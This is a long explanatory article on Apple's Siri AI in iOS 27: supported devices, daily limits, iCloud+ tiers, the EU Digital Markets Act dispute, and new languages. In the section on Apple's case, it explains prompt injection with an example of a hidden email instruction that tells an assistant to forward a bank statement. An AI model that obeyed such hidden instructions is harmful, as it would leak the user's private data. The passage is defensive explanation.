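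Siri AI may not work even on a supported device. Apple Intelligence takes up to 8 GB of storage on most models. It also doesn't work on devices bought in mainland China, even if the owner has since moved abroad. On the Vision Pro, Apple leaves Portuguese out of its list of Apple Intelligence languages, although the October announcement includes both Portuguese and the headset. Portuguese speakers may want to check before relying on Siri AI there.

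### Why many iPhones get the update without Siri AI

iOS 27 installs on the iPhone 11 and newer models, according to Gizbot's *How to Get Apple's New Siri AI in iOS 27 Beta*. Owners of an iPhone 11, 12, 13 or 14, or of a standard iPhone 15, can therefore install 27.2 but keep the older Siri. This is a large group. TechRepublic's *Siri AI Supported Devices* cites an estimate by Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, that more than half of iPhones do not support Apple Intelligence. Macs have no such gap, because macOS 27 runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips, and all of those support Siri AI.

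Whether a device is supported probably depends more on its memory than on the age of its chip. The iPhone 15 Pro, with 8 GB of memory, is supported, but the standard iPhone 15, released on the same day with 6 GB, is not. The basic 2025 iPad, with an A16 chip and 6 GB, is not on the list, but the 2021 iPad Pro, with an M1 and at least 8 GB, is. The A16's Neural Engine, the part of the chip that specialises in AI calculations, is faster on paper than the M1's, so speed does not explain the difference.

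A language model needs so much memory because the device has to hold its parameters there while it writes an answer. At four bits each, the 3 billion parameters of Apple's standard on-device model would fill about 1.5 GB, and the text being processed needs more. The operating system and the app on the screen also need memory. On a phone with 6 GB, iOS would often have to close other apps to make space.

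The chip still matters because it determines how quickly the phone can run the model. Apple could in principle send every request from an older phone to a server, but it would have to pay for more computing and move more personal data off the device.

### The more capable models

Some functions need more than the basic requirements. In June, Apple listed these devices for the advanced on-device features: the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, the iPhone Air, and the iPads, Macs and Vision Pro in the table's last column (iClarified, 2026). Apple's current page adds the iPhone Duo and "later" models, which should cover the iPhone 18 Pro.

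The standard iPhone 17 is not included. The cheaper iPhone 17e apparently isn't either, even though it came out after the 17 Pro. It was already on sale in June, but Apple left it off the list.

These devices can run the 20-billion-parameter model that Apple keeps in flash storage, and they need up to 14 GB of storage instead of 8 GB. The extra 6 GB is about the size one would expect for the model. Apple's 2025 technical report describes compressing the previous on-device model to two bits per parameter, and at that rate 20 billion parameters would take up 5 GB.

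The main benefit for users is in speech. According to AllThings.How, only these devices have controls for the pace and expressiveness of Siri's voice, while other Apple Intelligence devices get the new Siri without them. The larger model also makes dictation more accurate, but Apple labels that improvement "Available in English", a label it does not put on the voice controls. A Korean speaker who buys an iPhone 17 Pro for Siri AI may therefore get a more adjustable voice but no better dictation, and otherwise much the same assistant as on an iPhone 15 Pro.

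### Watches, earphones and home devices

An Apple Watch can use Siri AI only when paired with an iPhone that runs Apple Intelligence. A new watch paired with an iPhone 14 keeps the older Siri. The rule also affects watches in the EU, where iPhones do not have Siri AI.

iThinkDifferent's *Which Apple devices support Siri AI in iOS 27* explains the rule by saying that the watch leaves all AI computation to the phone. This is roughly right for Siri AI, since a watch has far less memory than a phone, and the phone also holds most of the emails and messages that Siri AI searches. But "all" probably goes too far for Apple Intelligence in general. Apple reserves up to 1.5 GB of storage on the watch itself and says that only some features need the iPhone nearby. One that doesn't is the enhanced Workout Buddy, which talks to the user during exercise.

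MacRumors notes that Siri AI is also available through AirPods and CarPlay, Apple's system for car displays. In both cases the user is talking to the phone, so the phone has to support Siri AI.

HomeView, Apple's $299 home display, is a newer addition to the devices that run Siri AI. Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) notes that early reviewers found it still failed at some basic tasks. Apple does not list the HomePod or the Apple TV 4K among the devices that run Apple Intelligence, and mentions them only as hubs that connect lights, cameras and other accessories in the Home app.

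It is unclear which languages Siri AI supports on HomeView. Apple's October 26 announcement named the systems for the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro, but not those for home devices. HomeView has since received update 27.2.2, so its software belongs to the generation that brought the five languages to the iPhone. Support for them is therefore plausible, but buyers who need one of these languages may want to confirm it first.

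### The minimum age

Siri AI is not available to anyone under 13, according to the announcement reproduced by MacDailyNews. Apple says in its usage terms that age restrictions may vary by region and that it may change them at any time. This could matter in South Korea, where the law requires a parent's consent to process the personal data of children under 14. Apple has not announced a higher age for Siri AI there.

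A younger child presumably keeps the older Siri, which can still set timers and make calls. The rule applies only to Siri AI, so it does not by itself remove other Apple Intelligence features. For example, Apple still offers Writing Tools, its earlier feature for proofreading and rewriting text, to users without Siri AI's writing help. Other features may have their own age limits.

Apple probably enforces the age limit using the date of birth in the user's Apple Account. If so, the limit wouldn't stop a ten-year-old from using Siri AI on a parent's iPad, and Siri AI could then use the parent's messages to answer the child's questions.

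### What counts toward the daily limit

Apple limits features that depend on its larger server models, because each request uses computing power in a data centre. Besides Siri AI, *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026) lists the photo tools Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing; the image generator Image Playground; the server models in the Shortcuts app; and other companies' apps that use Apple's models in Private Cloud Compute. Apple also warns of possible limits on Write with Siri.

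Everyday tasks such as setting a timer or creating a calendar event do not count toward the daily limit. Gizchina also lists texting as exempt. Many requests fall between these tasks and obviously demanding ones, and it is unclear whether they count. For example, finding a flight time in an email and texting it to a friend includes an exempt task, but the search may need a server model, and users cannot easily tell in advance whether it will.

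Apple has not published a numerical limit for any feature. It calls the free allowance for Siri AI "generous" and says limits can change with the type of feature, the complexity of the request, the demand on its systems and its own policies. A long research question could use more of the allowance than a short one, and a day's requests that normally fit within the limit might exceed it when demand is high. O'Boyle (2026), in *Apple iCloud subscribers get new perks depending on their price plan*, also found the standard limit unclear.

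As Hackett understands the rules, each device has a separate limit for each feature. Editing photos should therefore not use up the day's Siri requests, and someone who reaches the limit on an iPhone could continue on a Mac. Gizchina reports that the limits reset at midnight local time.

After a user reaches the daily limit, Siri AI stops taking what Apple calls "advanced requests" until the limit resets. It can still do simple things, much like the older Siri. Velasco (2026), in *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap Unless You Pay*, expects people who have grown used to conversing with Siri AI to miss it. Apple also reserves the right to slow down or suspend "unreasonable use", which includes automated requests, and decides what counts as unreasonable.

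### Paying for more

Apple's account of paid access changed several times during 2026. In June, it linked higher limits to iCloud+, its paid storage subscription. MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026) quotes the promise that "most" plans would include more access. On September 9, Apple said only that increased access would be available for a fee, and it mentioned iCloud+ plans only in connection with home cameras. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) describes paid access as a future option, and the October 26 announcement also said it would come "in the future". By then, readers could reasonably have expected a separate Siri subscription.

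The June plan turned out to be the right guide. In early November the Apple executive John Ternus said that expanded access would come through iCloud+, according to Quintet (2026), in *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use*. Apple published the terms on November 16. The free tier and the 50 GB plan both have the standard limit. These are the larger plans, with the US prices that Velasco gives:

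| iCloud+ plan | Price per month | Daily limit for Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times the standard |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times |

The 2 TB plan is the cheapest way to buy a large increase. It adds as many as four standard allowances at about $2.50 each, while the 12 TB plan adds as many as 19 at about $3.16 each. Nobody outside Apple knows the size of the standard allowance, so buyers cannot tell how many requests a plan will add. People who already pay for 200 GB or more get the increase at no extra cost. Members of a family plan share the additional allowance, and each device uses its own free allowance first.

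The rule is stricter in Shortcuts, where AFM Cloud Pro, Apple's most powerful server model, is available only with a plan of 200 GB or more.

The higher limits begin with version 27.3, for which Apple had given no date by November 18. It is less certain when the limits themselves begin. Khan (2026), in *Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited*, and Velasco present the limits as part of 27.3, but Apple was already describing them in the present tense in October, and its November terms clearly tie only the increase to 27.3. Users of 27.2 may therefore reach a limit they cannot yet pay to raise.

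TecStudio's *Brasil e Reino Unido ficam sem limite extra da Siri AI* (2026) reports, based on an Apple support document, that iCloud+ will not raise the limits in Brazil, the United Kingdom, South Korea or the EU. AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) notes that Apple has given no reason. Brazil and South Korea are the largest markets for Portuguese and Korean, two of the five new languages, so most people who use Siri AI in those languages will have the standard limit whatever they pay. Gizchina also mentions Canada, where the cheapest plan does not raise the limits, but that plan does not raise them in any country.

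### Two phones in Mexico City

Suppose two sisters in Mexico City, Lucía and Elena, both use their iPhones in Spanish and installed iOS 27.2 on October 26. Lucía has an iPhone 15 and Elena has an iPhone 15 Pro.

Elena can ask Siri AI when her Friday flight leaves and have it text the time to their brother. Lucía's iPhone 15 has the older Siri, so she has to look up the flight herself and then dictate the message. Her Apple Watch Series 11 is newer than Elena's Series 9, but it can't use Siri AI because it is paired with the iPhone 15. She can still use Siri AI in Spanish on her 2020 MacBook Air, which has an M1 chip.

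If the sisters share a 200 GB iCloud+ plan, 27.3 should give them extra requests once a device has used up its own allowance. Lucía can use them only on the Mac. To get Siri AI on her phone and watch, she would need a different iPhone, and a used 15 Pro would be enough.

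## Why iPhones, iPads and Watches in the EU do not have Siri AI

In the European Union, Siri AI works on the Mac and the Vision Pro but not on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. iPhone users there have only the older Siri, even if their phone meets every technical requirement and they speak a supported language. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that places special duties on the largest digital platforms. The European Commission, which enforces the law, says Apple chose to withhold the assistant.

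### What works where

Apple announced the restriction on June 8, 2026, the day it presented Siri AI, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). The 27.2 updates did not lift the restriction.

| Device | Siri AI in the EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, iPad | No | The DMA's duty to open features to rivals covers iOS and iPadOS |
| Apple Watch | No | It needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI |
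| Mac, Vision Pro | Yes | The duty does not cover macOS or visionOS |
| HomeView | Not sold | Apple cites the lack of Siri AI on iOS |

The restriction applies in all 27 EU member states, but not in Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, which are not members. On iPhones in the EU, Apple also withholds the separate Siri app, the new writing tools, a Siri mode in the camera and an expanded version of Visual Intelligence, which answers questions about what the camera shows.

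The summary at the top of Stan's (2026) article, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, wrongly counts Watch users among those who get Siri AI. Apple had ruled that out in its statement. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026), Apple set the launch of HomeView, its home display, for November 13 in eight countries and gave no date for the EU.

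A tester of the summer beta for Vision Pro reported in *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that Siri AI did not appear with a French account, even with the headset's language set to English and its region set to the United States. The tester said many other French owners had the same problem. This was more likely a fault in the beta than a deliberate restriction, because Apple's October announcement excludes only iOS, iPadOS and watchOS.

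The restriction also affects app developers in the EU, who cannot test Siri AI on an iPhone, iPad or Watch. In *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, one of them, Noel133708, asked Apple for an approved way to do so, such as access to a remote device. An Apple engineer replied with a link to the form for requesting interoperability with iOS. That form is for companies that want their own products to use an iOS feature, so it is an odd answer for someone who only wants to check that Siri can use an app. An EU developer with customers elsewhere can test the Mac version of an app, if there is one. Otherwise the developer has to find a tester outside the EU or release the Siri features untested.

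### How Apple determines that a device is in the EU

Apple does not explain in its June statement or its October announcement how an iPhone determines that it is in the EU. Apple could use the phone's location, the country of the owner's Apple Account, or both. The choice matters mainly to travellers.

Apple also held back the first Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024. A reply to SashaTheSmasher (2024), in *Apple Intelligence regional restrictions*, quotes Apple's rule. Apple blocked the features only for users who were in the EU *and* had an account registered there, and it said they would work for EU customers travelling elsewhere.

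Siri AI may follow a stricter rule. *Why Siri AI Isn't Available in the EU (and What Works)*, a blog article, reports that testers in June needed both their account and their location to be outside the EU. It adds that since iOS 17.4 the iPhone has used dedicated system services to determine its physical location, so a VPN would not help because it disguises only the internet connection. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* also says that changing the phone's settings will not get around the restriction.

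Under Apple's 2024 rule, a visitor from Boston would keep Siri AI in Rome, and a Roman would gain it in Boston. Under the rule the testers described, neither would have it. Apple applied its 2024 rule to other features, not Siri AI. The testers' rule is about Siri AI, but it comes from a blog's account of a beta. The DMA's wording fits the stricter rule better, because the act covers users "established or located in the Union", which includes both the tourist in Rome and the Roman on holiday. Travellers in either position cannot be sure of having Siri AI.

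### An iPhone and a Mac in Paris

Suppose Claire lives in Paris and has an iPhone 16, an Apple Watch and a MacBook Air, all set to French. She installs the 27.2 updates on all three as soon as they come out.

On the Mac, she can now ask Siri AI in French when her train to Lyon leaves on Friday and have it text the time to her brother. Her email and messages sync to the Mac, so Siri AI can find the booking there. Before the update, she would have had to set the Mac to English. Aymeric (2026) reported in *Siri AI* on October 5 that the assistant already answered in French on Macs in Europe, presumably in the test version, since the finished update was still three weeks away.

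Claire's iPhone has the same booking in its mailbox, but it has only the older Siri. That version can set an alarm for Friday morning but can't find the train booking. She also can't pick up her Mac conversation on the metro, because her phone doesn't have the Siri app. Her Watch has the older Siri too.

She can partly get around this by having Siri AI on the Mac save the departure time in Notes, which syncs to the phone. That works for questions she thinks of before leaving home, but people often need a platform number or a hotel address once they are on the way.

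### Why the law treats the iPhone and the Mac differently

The DMA applies to companies the Commission has designated as *gatekeepers*, and only for the services named in the designation. Apple's designated services are the App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate a service that falls short, as it did in 2024 with iPadOS, which was close to the monthly user threshold and far above the business user threshold. It has not designated macOS or visionOS. Mayo (2026), in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU*, and Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, both give this as the reason Siri AI can run on the Mac and the headset. Computer operating systems can be designated, as Microsoft's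 Windows has been, but the Mac has far fewer users.

The dispute is over the duty of *interoperability* in Article 6(7), which here means letting rival products use the same system features as Apple's own. A gatekeeper must provide effective access free of charge. It may protect the integrity of its system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and duly justified.

This duty arises because the Commission designated iOS. It has not designated Siri, although the DMA lists virtual assistants among the services it can designate. The duty matters for Siri AI because Siri AI relies on parts of iOS that other assistants cannot use, such as the Spotlight index and the actions that apps offer through App Intents. For example, the ChatGPT app on an iPhone can answer general questions, but it can't search Messages for the restaurant a friend recommended.

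The Commission can issue a *specification decision* that defines what interoperability requires. The procedure takes six months and carries no fine. The Commission opened two such procedures about Apple in September 2024, neither of which deals with AI assistants. One covers nine connectivity features for products such as watches and headphones, and the other covers how Apple handles requests for access.

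A case about Google gives a better idea of what the Commission might expect. In January 2026 it opened proceedings on the Android features that Gemini, Google's assistant, uses. The measures it proposed in April would let rival assistants send an email through the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo with friends. Siri AI performs the same kinds of action through App Intents. Apple announced Siri AI five months after those proceedings began, so the Commission did not invent its demand in response to Siri AI.

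If Apple released Siri AI on the iPhone without giving rivals the access the Commission considers necessary, it would risk a finding of non-compliance. The maximum fine is 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Apple would be more than $40 billion, or 20 percent for repeated infringements. Actual fines have been much smaller, such as the €500 million the Commission fined Apple in 2025 over App Store rules. The Commission can also order a company to change its product, which may worry Apple more than a fine.

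### Apple's case

Apple argues that the Commission's reading of the DMA, which it calls an "extreme interpretation", would make iPhones unsafe. It says it would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. Such an assistant could read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app without the user following each step.

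Apple adds that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos and to alter files and settings. One common method is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the assistant will read. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger. A language model receives the user's request and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction as well as the request. An assistant that can only summarise will produce a strange summary, but one that can also search files and send email may send the stranger the bank statement.

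Siri AI carries the same risk because it also reads email and acts in apps. Apple can build protections into Siri AI, such as the confirmation step and Private Cloud Compute, but it can't make a competitor's model resist hidden instructions. It also can't stop a competitor from keeping the data its assistant collects, although EU data protection law would apply.

Apple designed the *Trusted System Agent* as a solution, an intermediary through which other assistants would reach the same capabilities as Siri AI. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that Apple's EU proposal would have limited the data that assistants could access. Apple did not describe the mechanism in its June statement, but the earlier flight request can illustrate how it might work. A rival with direct access could search the whole mailbox, while one using the intermediary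 might only ask for the departure time. iOS would then find the email, pass on that one detail and ask the user to approve the text to Maya.

This would protect the rest of the mailbox but leave Apple in control of what its competitors can see. A rival whose model was better than Apple's at finding the right email might not be able to use that advantage, because Apple's software would do the searching. Whether the Trusted System Agent gives equal access therefore depends on details that Apple left out of the statement.

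Apple also proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the Trusted System Agent gradually over 18 months. Apple says the Commission refused this and every other proposal Apple had made over several months.

Apple was campaigning against the DMA well before this dispute. In its September 24, 2025 response to the first review of the act, Apple (2025) asked the EU to repeal the act or, failing that, to move enforcement from the Commission to an independent agency that would involve the EU's data protection and cybersecurity bodies. Apple therefore benefits if Europeans blame the act for a missing feature. Its security concerns may still be valid, and it raised similar ones in that response, nine months before it announced Siri AI.

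### The Commission's case

In response the next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the decision "Apple's and Apple's only" and said nothing in the DMA stops the company from introducing new products, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution. He compared the Commission to a police officer, who would not exempt a driver from the speed limit.

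Regnier also said that the Commission shares the concern for privacy and security. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes him as saying that Apple had been unable to develop interoperability solutions that met the EU's privacy and security standards. He is therefore not arguing that Europeans should accept less protection in return for more choice. Il Sole 24 Ore observes that the Commission turns Apple's accusation back on the company by presenting its plan as bad for innovation, privacy and users.

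The Commission explains on its question-and-answer page that Apple must let other companies use features equivalent to those it gives Siri, subject to user consent, and that it is not for Apple to decide who may innovate or which AI tools Europeans use. In Europa Press' *La Comisión Europea niega que la DMA bloquee Siri AI* (2026), Regnier says more bluntly that no gatekeeper may "close the market".

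The concern is that people may get into the habit of using Siri AI, which comes with the phone, learns from their data and becomes more useful as developers connect their apps to it. After 18 months, many might have no reason to try a competitor, even one with the same access. The DMA is meant to prevent this kind of advantage before it forms, whereas ordinary competition law usually deals with it years later. Regnier also said that Google powers Siri AI, which is roughly true of the underlying models, so a head start would favour a product that two gatekeepers had developed together.

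The Commission says an exemption would be illegal as well as unwise. The DMA allows only narrow exceptions. The Commission can suspend a duty if exceptional circumstances outside a company's control threaten the economic viability of its EU business, and it can grant exemptions on grounds of public health or public security. Delaying interoperability for a new assistant does not easily fit either exception.

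### Where the two accounts conflict

Apple and the Commission agree that they held talks before June, that Apple asked for about 18 months, and that the Commission refused. Much of their dispute is about how to describe these events. Apple calls the 18 months a gradual rollout of access, and the Commission calls them an exemption. Both descriptions can be accurate, because access would have arrived in stages and Apple would not have fully met the duty until the last one.

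It is true that nothing in the DMA prohibits Siri AI, but the act does set a condition for it that Apple considers dangerous. When Apple says it "will not be able to ship" Siri AI, it leaves out that it could do so by accepting the condition.

Apple and the Commission disagree about what Apple proposed. Apple says it designed a solution and shared a plan. The Commission writes that Apple developed no concrete proposal "that would comply with the DMA" beyond asking for an exemption. With that qualification, the Commission does not deny that Apple presented the Trusted System Agent. It may have seen a proposal and judged it inadequate, or it may have seen only an outline. The two sides also describe the effort differently. Apple describes several months of proposals, while Regnier spoke of "a few contacts". Outsiders can't settle either point without the documents.

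Apple and the Commission also disagree about what the Commission demanded. Apple says it would have to provide nearly unlimited access without essential protections, while the Commission says Apple would have to provide equivalent access with the user's consent. Both may be describing the same demand, because consent can mean different things. A user might agree once, when installing an assistant, that it may read all messages, or might approve each message before it goes out. Apple's warning is much more convincing if the Commission would accept only the first kind of consent. If Siri AI has to ask before sending a text, equal treatment would seem to let Apple require the same of rival assistants.

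On this reading, the gap may be narrower than the June statements suggest. Article 6(7) permits protective measures, and an intermediary could qualify as one if it gave competitors the same capabilities as Siri AI from the start. In its answer about Siri AI, the Commission objects to the 18 months but does not mention the Trusted System Agent. It may have unpublished objections to the design.

The Mac complicates Apple's argument about safety. Mac users can already let other companies' apps read almost all their files and control other software, and Apple offers Siri AI there without a Trusted System Agent. Apple could reply that the iPhone is safer because it has never allowed this, and that far more people carry one, including many who would not understand what they were approving. Even so, Apple accepts broad access with user consent on the Mac.

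### Outside opinion

Critics of the DMA say the delay hurts consumers. In an opinion article for EU Tech Loop and Euronews, Markeviciute (2026) writes that the Siri AI delay has turned the act from a "Brussels bubble debate" into a consumer issue. She says more companies are delaying or withholding features in the EU, and asks what measurable benefits the act has brought consumers and founders.

The Commission cites some evidence of benefits: Mozilla reported that use of Firefox on iPhones roughly doubled in France and Germany after the DMA required a browser choice screen. But Firefox started from a small base, and choosing a browser is much simpler than giving an assistant access to private messages. Nobody can yet measure the benefit of open access for AI assistants on the iPhone, because assistants don't have it yet, while the drawbacks for people like Claire are already visible.

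Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg journalist who covers Apple closely, suspects that the company is also holding Siri AI back for strategic reasons, so that frustrated customers will put pressure on the Commission. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, reports this as Gurman's assessment and stresses that Apple has not confirmed such a strategy. In its June statement, Apple names the DMA in the headline and tells customers whom to blame. This is consistent with Gurman's view, but Apple might have written the same headline if it sincerely believed its own account.

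In mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), Oliver Schwuchow goes further and calls Apple's argument a pretext. He thinks Siri AI was unfinished and lacked many European languages, so the EU was convenient to blame. This explains the facts less well, because Apple released the same unfinished, English-only beta in the United States and on Macs in the EU. If language had been the obstacle, Apple could have launched Siri AI on iPhones in Ireland, and by late October in France, Spain and Portugal as well.

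Schwuchow also argues, more plausibly, that Apple could have offered Siri AI in the EU without certain extras, as Google does with Gemini. A version that only answered general questions and searched the web would use few features that competitors lack, so the duty to share would matter less. But it would lose personal context and actions in other apps, which are the main reasons to use Siri AI instead of a chatbot. Apple may have preferred to offer nothing rather than a version that would disappoint people.

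The comparison with Google is also limited because Apple's position is riskier. Google already offered Gemini on Android when the Commission began to specify what access rivals should have, while Apple would be launching a new assistant after the Commission had told it that its plan did not comply.

### From accusations to negotiations

Tim Cook, then Apple's outgoing chief executive, spoke by video on June 30 with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for digital rules. An EU spokesperson called it a "constructive exchange on topics of common interest" and said work on those topics was continuing. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, noted that neither side gave details and concluded that they had agreed on very little. Europa Press (2026), in *Apple y la Comisión Europea mantienen un "intercambio constructivo"*, presented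 the meeting as a search for ways to bring Siri AI to the EU. The seniority of the two participants suggests that both sides wanted a solution, but the English release in September still left out EU iPhones.

In early October, Gurman said the best case was a delay of about five months, which would mean a launch around March 2027. Apple changed its wording on October 13, when it presented HomeView and other home products. It wrote in the small print that it was "working constructively with the EU in an attempt to find a path forward". Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, considered this the only new sentence on the subject, but a hopeful one. Apple repeated it later that month in its announcement of the five new languages, which MacDailyNews reproduces.

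In the June statement, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, accused the regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively", and Apple said they had failed to acknowledge clear dangers. In its October notice, Apple instead used the word "constructively" to describe what the two sides were doing together. It no longer mentioned security risks and did not name the DMA.

Some of the wording in the October sentence had appeared before. Federighi had promised in June to keep talking to regulators about "a path forward", and the EU spokesperson had used the word "constructive" after the June 30 call. A company also has good reason to stop insulting regulators while it is negotiating with them. The new wording is therefore good evidence that talks were continuing and had become friendlier, but weak evidence that they were close to an agreement, and Apple still gave no date.

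A second-hand report from November 2 is more encouraging. Schwuchow writes that the journalist Malte Kirchner heard at an Apple event the week before that the situation was "more optimistic" than the footnote suggested. Kirchner reported this in his podcast, *Apfelfunk*, but Schwuchow does not identify his source. Schwuchow thinks an agreement between Apple and the EU over alternative app stores may have cleared the way.

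Schwuchow expects Siri AI to leave beta and reach EU iPhones in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5. He bases this on Apple Intelligence, which Apple also withheld from EU iPhones at first and then released there with iOS 18.4 on March 31, 2025. That precedent shows Apple can resolve such a dispute within a year. But in December 2024 Apple was already telling EU customers to expect those features in April, and it had made no such promise about Siri AI when Schwuchow wrote his report. Spring 2027 is therefore a guess about both the negotiations and the software.

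## Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of 2026

Most speakers of the next four languages live outside the EU, so the dispute there affects few of them. In the October 26 announcement reproduced by MacDailyNews, Apple promised Siri AI in Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese "by the end of the year". Apple Intelligence has worked in all four since iOS 26.1, which added eight languages, as 9to5Mac reported. As of December 7, Apple had not publicly released Siri AI in any of the four, but the update expected to add them was nearly finished.

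### How close the release is

Apple gave developers the first test version of iOS 27.3 on November 3, a week after the 27.2 updates came out. Sina's *苹果iOS 27.3扩展Siri AI* (2026) reported that this version added all four languages, which would bring Siri AI to ten. Sina reprinted the report from the Chinese technology site IT Home, which credited MacRumors. Though second-hand, the report is plausible because the first test version of 27.2 also contained all the languages promised for that update.

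A second test version followed on November 16 and a third on November 30. *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here* (Blake, 2026) reported that the release candidate went to developers on December 7.

So far 27.3 has kept almost exactly to the pace of 27.2, which took 33 days from its first test version to its release candidate and another seven to reach the public. The first stage took 34 days for 27.3. Another seven would mean a release on December 14, which Blake considers likely but unconfirmed. *iOS 27.3 und Co* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) also gives mid-December as the expected date.

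A release on December 14 would leave 17 days before Apple's deadline. If testers find a serious fault, Apple can issue a second release candidate, and a week's delay would still leave time.

The finished update is less certain to include the languages. Apple removed the redesigned Health app from 27.2 before releasing that update, and it could do the same with a language that isn't ready. Neither Blake nor van Genabith (2026), in *Apple verteilt iOS 27.3 und Co. als Release Candidate*, mentions the four languages among the main changes, but they had little reason to, since they write for Canadian and German readers respectively. Apple kept its similar promise of five languages in October, and it will probably keep this one too.

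### Functions the four languages may lack

Apple Intelligence does less in some languages than in others, and Siri AI may follow the same pattern. These are the differences in Apple's list of requirements as it stood in early November, before 27.3:

| Function | Traditional Chinese | Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on Vision Pro | Yes | No |
| Live translation of text messages | Yes | Yes |
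| Live translation of calls, and through AirPods | Yes, for Mandarin | No |
| Summaries of voicemails and of recordings in Notes | Yes, for Taiwan and Hong Kong | No |

Based on the first row, Siri AI might not be available on the headset in three of the languages. But the list leaves out Portuguese on the headset, which suggests it may be out of date.

The last row could affect voicemail searches on a phone. Siri AI probably relies on transcripts to search voicemails, so a user who asks about a Turkish voicemail may get no answer if Apple cannot yet transcribe Turkish well.

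Apple also distinguishes fewer regional varieties of these languages than of French or Spanish. *iOS and iPadOS 26*, a feature list from before Siri AI, has entries for four national varieties of French and five of Spanish for most Apple Intelligence features. It has one entry for each of the four new languages. A single entry is reasonable for Turkish, but Traditional Chinese is used in places where people speak different languages.

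### Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau

Traditional Chinese is a script used in Taiwan, where most people speak Mandarin, and in Hong Kong and Macau, where most people speak Cantonese. Speakers of one language can't understand the other without learning it, which matters more for a voice assistant than the shared script.

**Taiwan** is the simplest case. It has about 23 million people, and Apple already supports Taiwanese Mandarin in several speech features, including Voice Control, which lets people operate the phone by speaking.

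**Hong Kong** has about 7.5 million people. Apple's software can recognise the Cantonese they speak, since the iOS 26 list includes it for Voice Control and for Live Captions, which turn speech into text on the screen. But for live translation of calls, the only form of Chinese on Apple's current list is Mandarin. The promise of "Chinese (traditional)" could mean that Siri AI will understand spoken Cantonese, or only that it will read and write the script. If it only handles the script, people in Hong Kong would have to type their requests or speak them in Mandarin.

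Typing would not solve everything, because many people in Hong Kong also text in Cantonese. They write "tomorrow" as 聽日, while people in Taiwan write 明天. In standard Chinese, the characters in 聽日 mean "listen" and "day". If a friend proposes dinner for 聽日, Siri AI has to recognize the Cantonese word to put the dinner on the right date.

**Macau** raises the same questions, but Apple's documents include less about it. Apple names Taiwan and Hong Kong in its entries for voicemail and note summaries, but not Macau. This may only be because the market is small, with fewer than 700,000 people.

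Apple's exclusions cover the EU and mainland China, but not Taiwan, Hong Kong or Macau. A compatible iPhone set to English should therefore already run Siri AI there, although Apple does not confirm this for each place.

The mainland rules can still affect people who live near the border. Sina reported that iPhones sold on the mainland gained Apple Intelligence with the 27.3 test version, but not the new Siri AI functions. An iPhone bought in Zhuhai would therefore lack those functions even if its owner lives in neighboring Macau. An iPhone bought in Hong Kong should keep Siri AI on a trip to Shenzhen, unless the owner's Apple Account is registered in mainland China.

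### Norway's position outside the EU

Nearly all of the roughly five million people who speak Norwegian live in Norway. The country is not in the EU, but it belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It is therefore less clear whether the restriction applies to iPhones in Norway.

Apple's wording suggests that its EU exclusion does not cover Norway. In a footnote to its June statement, Apple defines the EU as the 27 member states and lists them all, and Norway is not among them. An iPhone 16 in Bergen, set to English, should therefore have been able to run Siri AI since September 14. This conclusion is based on the text of the exclusion, not on a test in Norway.

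Apple's promise of Norwegian suggests the same thing. Apple gave a date for Norwegian but not for Danish or Swedish, which are closely related to it and joined Apple Intelligence in the same update. If iPhones in Norway could not run Siri AI, a Norwegian version would be useful to very few people.

The legal position is less clear, because an EU law does not automatically apply in Norway. A joint committee of the EU and the three other EEA countries first has to add it to the EEA Agreement, and Norway then has to put it into national law. The EU marked the Digital Markets Act as relevant to the EEA, so it expects the act to be added. The committee had not done so by 2025, and it is unclear whether it has since. Until both steps are complete, the act does not oblige Apple to open iPhones in Norway to rival assistants.

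Apple has treated Norway differently from the EU before. In 2024, it allowed alternative app stores on iPhones to comply with the act, but only in EU member states.

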